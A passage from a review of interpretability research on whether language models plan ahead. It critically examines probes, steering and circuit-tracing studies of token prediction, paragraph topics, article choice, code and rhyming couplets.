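A high Q means that the feature mainly affects tokens after the next one, as a pre-cached feature should. Many features with very high or very low Q concerned code or other formal text. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a hidden state. The map relied more on low-Q features than on high-Q ones. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and say that looking ahead happens because neighbouring predictions use similar information, not because of implicit planning.

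The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A feature for "accountant" that makes the model write "an" has a large effect on the next token, which lowers its Q, and also helps to predict the token after that. It would look like a breadcrumb in this experiment even though it meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The measurement also averages over ordinary text, where a model may rarely need to plan. Neither study reports a myopia gap for a model with more than 2.8 billion weights. Both trained their language models on passages of only 64 tokens, which are too short to show whether a model prepares for the next page.

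## Reading upcoming text from hidden states

Decoding studies cover longer stretches of text than the experiments on pre-caching. Researchers save a model's hidden states before it writes a passage, then use a probe or another decoder to predict the passage from them. They can predict exact words a few tokens ahead, what the model's next paragraph will be about, and some properties of a whole answer. Several of these studies call their results planning, but a decoder can succeed even if the model has no plan.

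### The next few tokens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tried to predict several tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The state at "in" has to produce "New", but it might also contain "York" and "City".

The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each layer and for each distance up to three tokens beyond the next one. As a second decoder, they copied the hidden state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and let GPT-J continue from there. Ordinary prompts mostly did worse than the linear probes, so they trained a prompt of ten artificial vectors to extract as much information about the upcoming tokens as possible. With this prompt, accuracy on the token after the next one peaked at about 48 percent,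 compared with 20 percent for a bigram model. The peak came in the middle layers, whereas the next token itself was easiest to read from the last layer.

The figure of 48 percent overstates how much a single state encodes about upcoming tokens. The test included only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The researchers also added the intervening tokens to the new prompt, so GPT-J already had "New" in its context when predicting "York". For states at tokens that begin a lower-case word, the linear probes, which were not given the intervening tokens, were right 21 to 26 percent of the time at layer 14, compared with 52 percent for the trained prompt.

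Accuracy also depended heavily on how predictable the text was. When GPT-J's confidence in the next token was at least 90 percent, the trained prompt correctly predicted the token after that one 95 percent of the time. When confidence was below 30 percent, accuracy was 26 percent. Accuracy was no higher for long names than for other text.

More recent models don't seem to encode exact words much further ahead in ordinary text. As a control for their work on rhyme, Ma and Rui had three models continue 1,200 passages from a large public collection, always taking the most probable token. For each layer and distance, they trained a linear probe to predict the later token, counting it as correct if that token was among its top five predictions. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead, no layer of any model did better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. Similar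 probes did much better on the last word of a rhyming line, which was about eight tokens away on average, so distance alone does not explain the failure.

This control concerns exact tokens. A hidden state could represent the claim that a bridge is unsafe without specifying the eighth word. Studies of longer stretches of text therefore test for more general properties.

### Properties of a whole response

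Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. They used four chat models with seven or eight billion weights and the base versions of the same models. Small neural networks then had to predict one of six attributes of the coming response:

- its length
- the number of steps in a maths solution
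- the animal that would appear in a story
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether it would take the right side on a factual claim.

The probes beat chance on all six. For the chat models, predicted and actual lengths were strongly correlated. The probes also kept some of their accuracy on a different dataset for the same task, for example when trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another. But when Dong and colleagues asked the models themselves to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates had little relation to the real lengths.

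For two attributes, the researchers also applied the probes while the model was writing. Accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle and high again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview, then writes more locally, and returns to a clear plan as the context grows. But they had trained these probes on states at the end of the prompt, so the drop could simply mean that states in the middle of a response have a different format.

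Dong and colleagues count any successful probe as evidence of planning, although they leave open whether the hidden states influence the response. Someone who had read only the prompts could often predict several of the same attributes. A request to explain the causes of a war will get a longer reply than a request for a date, and a model is more likely to get an obscure medical question wrong than an easy one. Comparing a probe's accuracy with chance does not rule out that the probe relies on such cues in the prompt.

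Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. Each prompt contained the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. They kept the stories that led to one of the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict which of the four the model would choose. On Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 (on a scale where 1 is perfect) at every layer except the first. It scored lower on most of the other models.

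They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's final hidden states into the first at every layer. If those states had stored which animal would appear, the new sentence should have contained the second animal. This happened less than 10 percent of the time in every model. In most cases, the original animal still appeared.

The likely reason is that the model could still attend to the rest of the first story. If a story begins beside a pond, a probe can learn to predict a frog even if the model doesn't use the pond to choose a frog until it reaches the noun. Hanna and Ameisen add that the words before the animal were usually generic. In one continuation, a "small, curious fox" ran into a garage, but many other animals could have been small and curious. So even if the model had stored its choice of animal earlier, that choice would have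 failed their second condition for planning, because it had not shaped the words before the animal.

The experiment shows that a probe can predict a later word from a state that has little influence on that word. It does not rule out a plan stored across several positions, since it replaced the states at only one.

### The next paragraph

A paragraph break is a natural place to look for longer plans, because the model has finished one topic and must start another. Many models represent the break as a single double-newline token. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) reported that copying the hidden states at this token into another run transferred a significant amount of information about the next paragraph.

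In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) measured how well two decoders could reconstruct a language model's next paragraph from its hidden states. They had Llama 3.2 3B write up to a million texts on varied subjects and saved its states at each double newline for the decoders to use.

The first decoder needs no training. It gives the same model a prompt containing only a start-of-text marker and a double newline, replaces the states at the newline with the saved ones, and lets the model write up to 128 tokens. The model cannot attend to the original text, so anything it writes about the original subject must come from the saved states.

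The second decoder uses SONAR, a separate system that compresses a passage into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can turn such a vector back into text. The researchers trained a linear map from the saved states r to the SONAR vector v of the paragraph that Llama went on to write:

v ≈ Wr + b

SONAR's decoder then converts the predicted vector into words. Passages with similar meanings should have similar vectors, so the map can capture a subject without predicting the exact wording.

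As reference points for both decoders, Pochinkov and colleagues used texts that the model wrote after seeing some of the real paragraph. For the five-token baseline, they gave the model the almost empty prompt followed by the paragraph's first five tokens. The table shows the average similarity between each reconstruction and the original, measured with a model that compares the meanings of texts.

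| Method | Information available | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | None | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | States at the double newline | 0.43 |
| Five-token baseline | First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Linear map and SONAR | States at the double newline | 0.55 |
| Writing the paragraph again | All the earlier text | 0.82 |
| SONAR alone | The paragraph itself | 0.94 |

The saved states were therefore about as useful as five tokens of the coming paragraph, though the decoders did not necessarily recover the next five tokens. An opening such as "Sourdough bread needs a" reveals the paragraph's subject, so a model can write something similar without knowing the rest.

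A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the reconstructions in more detail. The SONAR method produced a paragraph on the same subject as the original, or in a related field, 76 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the transplant and 4 percent for the empty prompt. But only 3 percent of the SONAR paragraphs shared details and some supporting facts with the original, compared with 15 percent for the transplant and 17 percent for the five-token baseline. Both methods recovered the upcoming paragraph's topic from the states much more often than its details.

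Results for whole documents were weaker. The researchers trained a similar map to predict a short outline of the full text from the states at the newline after the prompt. The predicted outlines usually had the right general subject, which the prompt had already supplied, but only 24 percent shared even minimal details with the real ones.

Pochinkov and colleagues also looked at when the information appears. They had Gemma 2 9B write about one topic and then another, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture, and transplanted states from tokens around the break. Over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the double newline, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. They conclude that the model plans relatively little ahead and forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches the break. However, a state from the middle of a sentence makes the model finish that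 sentence, so the transplant could fail to reveal the next topic even if the state contains it.

The transplant is a stronger test than a probe because it shows that the saved states can make the model write about a subject. But the prompt was almost empty, so it offered no competing subject. In the original text, the model could also attend to the instructions, as it apparently did in Hanna and Ameisen's animal experiment. A fairer test would transplant the states into a full document on a different subject and see which of the two the model writes about.

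### Horizons and unused paths

A trained probe may solve part of the task by itself. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried to avoid this by compressing hidden states without specifying what information to keep. An encoder network turns a group of states into a vector, then replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed-size list. The entry's number is the code. A second network is trained to rebuild the original states from the code, and training adjusts both networks and the list together.

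Compression can lose information but cannot create it, so the mutual information that the researchers measure between two codes, Z_A and Z_B, cannot exceed that between the original groups of states, G_A and G_B:

I(Z_A; Z_B) ≤ I(G_A; G_B)

A high value estimated from enough data must therefore come from a real relationship between the states. A low value is harder to interpret, because the compressor may have discarded the relevant detail.

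One study measured how far ahead small transformers plan, using models trained from scratch for the purpose. It compressed all the states computed from the prompt, except those in the last layer, into one code. It then measured the mutual information between that code and codes for the last-layer states at later positions, which determine each token the model writes. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information was highest for the first token and about a fifth as large ten tokens later.

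The pattern was different when the model had to find a path through a graph. On short paths with two nodes between the start and the goal, the prompt's hidden states had more information about the second node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. But the second node is also easier to find because it is next to a goal that never changes, so the result could reflect this difference in difficulty rather than the order of computation.

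To test whether models hold information about solutions they don't write, the researchers built graphs with two correct paths and an incorrect decoy path. The three paths shared no intermediate nodes. When a model wrote one correct path, the researchers compared how much information the prompt's hidden states contained about the other correct path and about the decoy. The table includes models trained to predict several future tokens at once.

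| Path length | Training | Problems solved | Information on unused correct path, divided by information on decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Next token | 92% | 7.60 |
| Short | Several tokens | 88% | 6.29 |
| Long | Next token | 60% | 1.45 |
| Long | Several tokens | 85% | 1.82 |

The prompt described all three paths, so storing the graph would not by itself explain why the unused correct path stood out. The models had apparently computed something about which paths were correct. They could have done this without comparing two answers, because a search backwards from the goal would pick out both correct paths even if the model then used only one of them. The evidence is weaker for long paths, where the ratios were much closer to 1.

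### When the decoder does the inference

Part of the difficulty in interpreting all these results is that a model's future text depends on its past. If a model always picks the most probable token, the prompt x completely determines the response y. Each hidden state h is also computed from the prompt:

y = G(x),  h = H(x)

A decoder that recovers enough of the prompt x from the hidden state h can work out something about the upcoming text y by itself. At the extreme, a decoder as powerful as the model could recover the prompt and run the same computation. Simple probes can do less of this, but even a linear probe can learn that stories about ponds tend to contain frogs.

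One safeguard is to compare the probe with a predictor given only the text. If that predictor does as well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence of anything special in the model's computation. If the probe does better, the model has at least made the information more accessible, though it might not use it.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how hard it is to design such a comparison. Its experiments test whether a model that chooses between two routes also represents the route it rejects. For example, action A might lead through nodes K, M and R to a large reward, and action B through P, T and W to a small one. The prompt lists the individual steps in mixed order, and the model, Gemma 4 31B, answers only "A" or "B". Sion then tried to identify T, the second node on the rejected route, from the hidden state just before the answer.

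The probe gave each of the six nodes a score,

s(c) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)

where z is the hidden state, e(c) is a vector for the label of node c, and U and V are matrices learned in training. Sion tested it on pairs of problems in which the rejected route changed but the best action did not. A pair counted as correct only if the probe identified the right node both times, so independent guesses would succeed on 1/36 of pairs, or 0.028.

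Sion fixed the probe, the baselines and the criterion for success in advance, then ran the test once on 293 pairs. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of them. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's answer, with no access to hidden states, succeeded on 19.5%. If the probe had beaten chance but not this baseline, comparing it only with chance would have made it look successful.

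The probe failed because of its label vectors, which Sion had taken from the model's vocabulary without any context, so the failure did not show that the model lacked the information. In follow-up tests, the same probe could not reliably identify even the first node on the chosen route, which is given explicitly in the prompt. When Sion replaced the label vectors with hidden states from the places where the labels appeared in the prompt, accuracy on pairs rose to 0.688 on the development data.

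Process of elimination explains this apparent success. Only M and T are two steps from the start, so a decoder that can identify M as part of the chosen route can also identify T. A control that used this method scored 0.818, higher than the probe that decoded T directly.

Sion therefore built matched problems in which elimination could not work. The rejected route now split in two, with one continuation leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two problems in each pair swapped which continuation led to the reward, but kept the same labels, chosen route and best action. The lines that differed came after the labels in the prompt, so the label vectors for the two candidates were identical in both problems. A decoder that used only those vectors and the model's answer would pick the same candidate both times and be right half the time. To do better, a decoder would need information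 from the state just before the answer.

The probe's accuracy was 0.521, not significantly above one half (p = 0.18). It passed two sensitivity checks, identifying the first node on the chosen route among 12 candidates with 0.886 accuracy and the rewarded continuation of that route with 0.756 accuracy. It passed the first check only after Sion enlarged the training set. Accuracy on that check was 0.394 with about 218 training problems and 0.752 with 852. A probe trained on too little data can therefore miss information that is present, which is also a reason for caution about Ma and Rui's result at eight tokens.

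Before collecting the data, Sion changed the scoring rule to score each problem separately. The original rule counted pairs in which both answers were correct, with a supposed chance level of 0.25. But a decoder with no information about the answers will get both right half the time and both wrong half the time if it always picks opposite candidates in the two problems. In a simulation, the original rule counted this decoder as successful every time.

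The matched test was exploratory and used one model, so it is weak evidence that the rejected route is missing from the model's states. When the differing lines came before the labels, accuracy rose to 0.703, which suggests that the information was available in some form when the label vectors could also carry it. A model might ignore the rejected route because it can start from the largest reward and follow the steps backwards until it reaches "A" or "B", without working out where the other action leads. In the graphs that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used, the same method would also pass through the unused path, because both correct paths end at the goal.

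## Planning one or two words ahead in grammar and code

English grammar allows a simple causal test of planning. If changing a model's representation of "accountant" also changes the article before it, the model is using that representation to choose an article that fits the upcoming noun.

*We found an neuron in GPT-2*, a LessWrong post, describes an early attempt to find out how a model chooses between "a" and "an". The prompt described someone picking a pear from a pear tree and ended with "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64 percent. When the researchers changed "apple" to "lemon", the model switched to "a", and restoring a single neuron to its value in the apple run recovered half of the difference in scores. But this neuron mostly just raises the score of "an", so it explains only the last step of the choice. The model also predicted "an"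 too rarely. It was the top prediction only 1,500 times in a sample of 10 million tokens, though it occurred 12,000 times.

### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen traced the earlier steps in Qwen-3, a family of open models. Their test set had 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". They put a completed example before each one so that the models would continue with an article. The right article was "a" for 353 of the descriptions, so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 percent of the time.

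The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights did that. The share of "an" items that a model got right rose with size and exceeded 80 percent only in the models with 14 billion weights or more. When the researchers supplied the correct article, the smaller models' accuracy on the noun was generally above 60 percent, so they often had the right noun available.

In the 14-billion-weight model, the circuit for "an" works as follows:

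1. By the word "is", the description has activated features for accountants and accounting.
2. These activate features that raise the score of "accountant" or its opening letters, "acc".
3. Those features activate others that raise the score of the right article.
4. The model writes "an".

The features for accounting also activate when ordinary text is about accounting, so the model seems to have no special kind of feature for planned words.

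To test the circuit, Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the planned noun. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of "an" on items the models had got right. Multiplying them by five greatly raised the probability of "an" on items the models had got wrong, even in the models with four and eight billion weights. Neither change had much effect on items that needed "a", which fits with "a" being the default. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help.

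The noun features might have affected the article only because the vector for "accountant" happened to resemble the one for "an", so that boosting the first directly raised the score of the second. To test this, the researchers changed the noun features while holding the model's other features at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and the fivefold boost now did harm as often as it helped. Most of the influence must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote the article.

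These interventions measured only the article, so they test backward planning but not whether the same features lead to the noun. Two other experiments give some evidence about the noun. When the researchers forced the wrong article, the best models still wrote the intended noun 30 to 40 percent of the time, so the noun does not depend entirely on the article. When they boosted the noun features in the middle of children's stories, the models often wrote the noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. The features can promote the noun, but they apparently prepare the article only where the text already calls for one.

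On these items, a model that predicts the article only from how common each one is has an average loss of 0.78 bits on the article. Identifying the noun first can bring that loss close to zero.

### Verbs, genders and measure words

Hanna and Ameisen built two similar tests. In one, the model completes sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" and must write "is" if one remains and "are" otherwise. In the other, it completes Spanish descriptions with "el" or "la", depending on the gender of the noun that comes next.

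| Choice | Items | More common form | Rarer form | Effect of changing the planned word's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | 458 | "a": recall above 0.8 in every model | "an": above 0.8 only from 14 billion weights | Large for "an", almost none for "a" |
| are / is | 360 | "are": high in every model | "is": perfect from 8 billion weights, poor below | Clear for "is" only |
| el / la | 411 | "el": generally high, never perfect | "la": never above 0.6 | Little |

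The circuits for "is" often contained features for the number 1, which activated features that promote "is". Features for larger numbers were less common.

The Spanish test mostly failed because the models had few features active for the coming noun. The few the researchers found responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. The researchers suggest that Qwen-3 is not very capable in Spanish. The models did better in Chinese, where a counted noun needs a measure word, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test of only ten sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another, and the measure word changed to match in 20 percent of cases for the weakest model and 52 percent for the strongest.

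Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks that do the most to lower the loss.

### Is "an accountant" one stored unit?

The model might treat "an accountant" as one long word made of several tokens. Writing "an" would then not be planning in any interesting sense, just as writing "Lei" on the way to "Leiden" is not. Hanna and Ameisen argue that this explanation is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the model also prepares the verb.

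The reply is reasonable but not decisive, since "there is 1" is also a common phrase. Better evidence comes from the small models' mistakes, since they computed the right number but wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog". If "is 1" were a single unit, a model that had computed "1" should have written "is" before it. The smaller models evidently compute the number without using it to choose the verb, and the larger ones have learned to use it.

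Made-up words provide a stronger test, because no model can have stored a phrase that contains a word it has never seen. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports such a test on three models with one to three billion weights. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on sound, not spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee first trained a classifier to predict from a token's embedding (the vector that represents it before the first layer) whether the word starts with a vowel sound or a consonant sound. The training words all had matching spelling and sound, like "apple" and "banana", but the classifier was also right on 129 of 132 exceptions such as "hour". A single direction d held the information, and after Kim and Lee removed d, a new classifier did no better than chance.

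They then created 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of real words. Starting from a random vector z, they set the amount α of the sound direction (with d of length 1):

z(α) = z − (z · d) d + α d

They inserted each artificial word into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ..." and asked the models to translate it into English. The models chose "a" for nearly all of the artificial words when α was at the average for consonant sounds, and "an" for most of them when it was at the average for vowel sounds. The models had therefore learned a general pattern that they could apply to words they had never seen. This is good evidence against the stored-unit explanation, although the models did not have to come up with the word themselves, because it was already in the prompt.

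### A forecast of the next word

Kim and Lee also used ordinary Wikipedia text to test whether the hidden state just before an article could predict the word after it. They trained a linear map from that state to the final-layer state at the article, which the model uses to predict the next word. In the late layers, the map's top five predictions included the actual word about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy was much lower when they repeated the test at randomly chosen words in similar passages, with the map predicting the word after the chosen one. In a model with 70 billion weights, accuracy was 82 percent at articles and 45 percent at random words. As in *Future Lens*, whose method they adapted, the test included only cases where the model's own top predictions were correct.

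To test whether the model uses this forecast, they ran the map backwards to find the direction in the earlier hidden state that corresponds to d. Then they replaced the hidden state's component along that direction with its average for the other article. This changed the model's choice of article in 84 to 90 percent of cases in the best layer of each small model, and in 86 percent in the large one. The same method changed the article in 75 percent of cases in French and 66 percent in Italian, where the form of the article can also depend on the sound of the next word.

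Kim and Lee conclude that the models forecast the word after the article and use its sound to choose the article. Their results support this conclusion, but the steering experiment has another possible explanation. The article almost always shows whether the next word starts with a vowel sound, so the map could learn to predict a vowel sound from a state that already favours "an". Running the map backwards would then partly recover the model's choice of article, and changing that choice would flip the article without involving a forecast. The steering worked only in the last layers, after the forecast had appeared, which is consistent with this explanation. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computation, and they did not report whether steering also changed the noun.

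Even if a model does use a forecast to choose between "a" and "an", it may not forecast a specific word. "An" requires only that the next word start with a vowel sound, so the model could choose correctly by predicting that sound alone. In "an experienced accountant", the noun has no effect on the article.

### Steering the answer to a question

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights and measured both the noun and the article. They arranged 20 nouns into 20 pairs, each with one noun that takes "an" and one that takes "a", such as "eye" and "heart". For each noun, they averaged the hidden states from 13 questions with that answer. They multiplied the difference between a pair's two averages by 1.5 and added it at one token near the end of a new question. The last word of the question usually worked best, but the question mark worked better in some Llama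 and Qwen models.

Steering shifted the articles in the expected direction in all 23 models. For example, steering from "eye" towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common. The noun itself was harder to change. When a question pointed clearly to one noun, steering produced the other noun much less often than asking directly about that other noun did. Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan is spread over several positions and layers, so changing one position or layer replaces only part of the plan.

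Maar and colleagues' results may not conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that the smallest models always choose "a", because steering can change how often a model produces "an" even if the model is bad at choosing when to use it. Maar and colleagues also reported results from the layer and position that worked best for each model, which makes finding an effect more likely.

The steering vector is imperfect evidence because it contains everything that differs on average between questions about eyes and questions about hearts, which could include a separate preference for "an" or "a". Steering could then change the article even if the model doesn't use the noun to choose it.

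A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B uses verbs to address this problem. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the model had to continue an answer that began "Now there". Steering the model from 3 towards 1 at the question mark made it write "is" 93 percent of the time and "1" 58 percent of the time. When the researchers wrote "is" into the answer without steering, the model never continued with "1". Steering must therefore have affected the number directly and not only through the verb.

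However, this case was unusually successful. Across all the questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number to 1 only 9 percent of the time. In the other direction, it changed the verb to "are" in 53 percent of cases but never changed the number from 1 to 3. One would expect this if the vector partly carried the verb separately from the number.

### Planning and improvising in code

Code allows tests of planning over slightly longer distances, because an early symbol often makes sense only given a later one. Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to Gemma 2 2B on 60 short Python problems that its instruction-tuned version could solve. To count as planning, a feature had to promote a later token and also affect the tokens leading up to it. They labelled 13 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabelled.

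In one planning case, the model had to write a program that arranged a list of digits into the largest possible number. To sort the list first, it wrote "digits" and then "sort". Just before it wrote "digits", a feature that promoted "sort" was active. When the researchers subtracted this feature, the model started with a different variable, never sorted the list and failed the tests.

Another program had to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. Features promoting "1" were active eight tokens before the "1" appeared, when the model was about to write the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Without these features, the model closed the bracket and left out the rule.

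A third case is less convincing. The model computed tetrahedral numbers with the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and Nainani and colleagues traced its plan for the 2 back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" came before the prompt mentioned tetrahedral numbers, and information in a transformer moves only forwards, so the hidden state at "find" cannot have held a plan for this formula. Subtracting the feature may have changed how the model processed the request, which would meet the criteria without any planning. Features at later positions could still have carried a plan.

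The researchers found no rule for predicting when the model plans. The model switched between planning and improvising within a single program, and it also improvised when they asked it to complete a rhyming couplet.

Decoding studies suggest that models hold information about code much further than one or two words ahead. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that probes could predict the outcomes of a coding agent's edits up to 25 steps in advance. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) used a probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict whether the model would solve a problem at its first attempt. The probe ranked a random success above a random failure 88 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for a prediction based on prompt length. But like the earlier probes for correct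 answers, it may only have detected which problems were hard.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Most of these experiments used models that had been trained further after next-token prediction. Results from the base versions show how much of the ability existed before that further training. Hanna and Ameisen found that base Qwen-3 models with at least 1.7 billion weights were better at choosing "an" than the tuned versions. On the verb task, only the tuned models learned to write "is" reliably, although the base models could also work out the number. The researchers suggest that each kind of training helped most with the tasks it resembled, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics.

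Nainani and colleagues found a similar mixture in code. The base version of Gemma solved all 11 problems on which the tuned version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned version planned. The planning problems may have been harder. In many of them, though, the base model also had features that met the criteria for planning, and some of its mistakes came from promoting the wrong token. In the problem about tetrahedral numbers, its features promoted a minus sign as well as the 2, and it wrote an incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

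## Planning the rhyme of a couplet

A rhyming couplet tests planning over a longer distance than "an accountant". The last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, and the words before it have to make it a sensible ending. A researcher can also change the rhyme without changing the poem's subject, then check whether the model writes a different line to reach the new ending.

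The test has a weakness, because the rhyme sound is already in the text when the second line begins. A model could choose an ending in advance and write towards it, or it could start the line without having chosen one and use the earlier rhyme word only when the line is nearly over. In both cases, hidden states would contain information about the rhyme, and changing that information could change the last word.

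### A carrot and a rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for the rhyme and the subject only when it reached the last word. When they traced the circuit back from "rabbit", they found important parts of it at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line.

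The circuit works as follows:

1. Features at "it", the end of the first line, activate features for rhymes with that sound.
2. The rhyme features activate features for possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit", at the newline.
3. Just before the last word, these activate features that raise the score of "rabbit".

Neither "rabbit" nor "habit" appears in the prompt, so the hidden state at the newline contains more than a copy of the rhyme sound.

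To test the circuit, the researchers suppressed the features for both words at one token and added a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. They repeated this at each token in turn. The change affected the last word only when they made it at the newline.

The researchers then looked at the words leading up to the rhyme. In the circuit for "like", the "rabbit" features at the newline activated features for comparisons, which are normally active just before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", a line that suited the other candidate. The planned word had therefore affected the choice of "like", three words before it.

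Adding the feature for a new word could change the whole line. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature added at the newline, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When Lindsey and colleagues added the "green" or "rabbit" feature in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70 percent of the time.

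That figure measures only how often the last word changed. In some of the successful lines, the earlier words did little to set up the last one. One poem began "There once was a bot named Claude", and when the researchers added "green", Claude continued "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fitted. The evidence that Claude writes towards its planned word comes from examples like the carrot couplet, and the researchers did not report how often Claude does this.

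Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the other half, or the model may not always plan. Suppressing the "rabbit" features gives better evidence of a plan than adding new features, because the model had activated the "rabbit" features itself.

### Putting the plan into words

In May 2026, researchers returned to the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a new tool. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tool consists of two further copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state:

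loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the hidden state, z is the verbalizer's description and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The training data do not include correct descriptions of the states. A description scores well if the reconstructor can recover the state from it. In the versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the reconstructed states accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation among the originals.

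At the newline after "grab it", the description of Opus 4.6's hidden state repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending. To find out whether this had anything to do with what the model wrote, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor convert both versions into hidden states. The difference between the two, Δ, gave them a steering direction, which they added at the newline only:

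h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the size of the state. When α was 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong. The one for this couplet included "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the poem. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across a description and check them with other methods. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model and writes hundreds of tokens about every hidden state.

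The carrot couplet is a difficult case for this tool, because a verbalizer that recognised a carrot and the words "grab it" might guess "rabbit" without finding it in the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the hidden state contains. Before the main training, they asked another Claude model to write summaries describing what a language model would expect to come next, and taught the verbalizer to imitate them. This could make its descriptions sound like plans.

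The steering experiment only partly answers this objection. Adding a direction for mice may make a model write about mice whether or not it had planned to write about a rabbit. The new ending didn't rhyme with "grab it", and the line about the ferocious mouse kept the original comparison, so there is little sign that the model wrote a different line to prepare for the new word.

The researchers also replaced the whole state at the newline with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. The method therefore gives stronger evidence for the earlier finding about Haiku than for a plan in Opus. The researchers suggest that Opus may store its plan at another layer or spread it over several tokens.

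### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen found a different mechanism in Qwen-3. They had a 32-billion-weight model write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines for the other models to complete. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed perfectly about 60 percent of the time and at least matched the vowel, as "craze" does with "page", about 80 percent of the time.

For each model, they traced circuits for up to 100 couplets that rhymed. One began "Fury burns where calm once stayed", and the 14-billion-weight model continued "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". In the larger models, the circuit typically works like this:

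1. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
2. Later in the line, features become active that indicate the line is about to end.
3. These features direct attention to the end of the first line, where other features mark a line ending.
4. Attention brings the features for the "-ayed" rhyme forward to the current position.
5. The rhyme features raise the scores of rhyming words until the model writes one, here "laid".

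On this account, the model only has to look up the rhyme in time to use it. It does not need to choose "laid" before it begins the line, or even keep track of the rhyme while writing the first few words.

The researchers tested the circuit by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the activations of the original features by −3 and added features from a couplet with a different rhyme at seven times their normal strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion weights then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, which is substantial given how often they rhymed without steering. This meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition for forward planning.

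The words in between changed too, but those changes did not necessarily prepare for the new rhyme. To check, the researchers removed the last word from the lines each model had written with and without steering, then steered the model towards the new rhyme while it completed each line. If the words of the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, that line should have been easier to complete with it. The model did about equally well with both lines.

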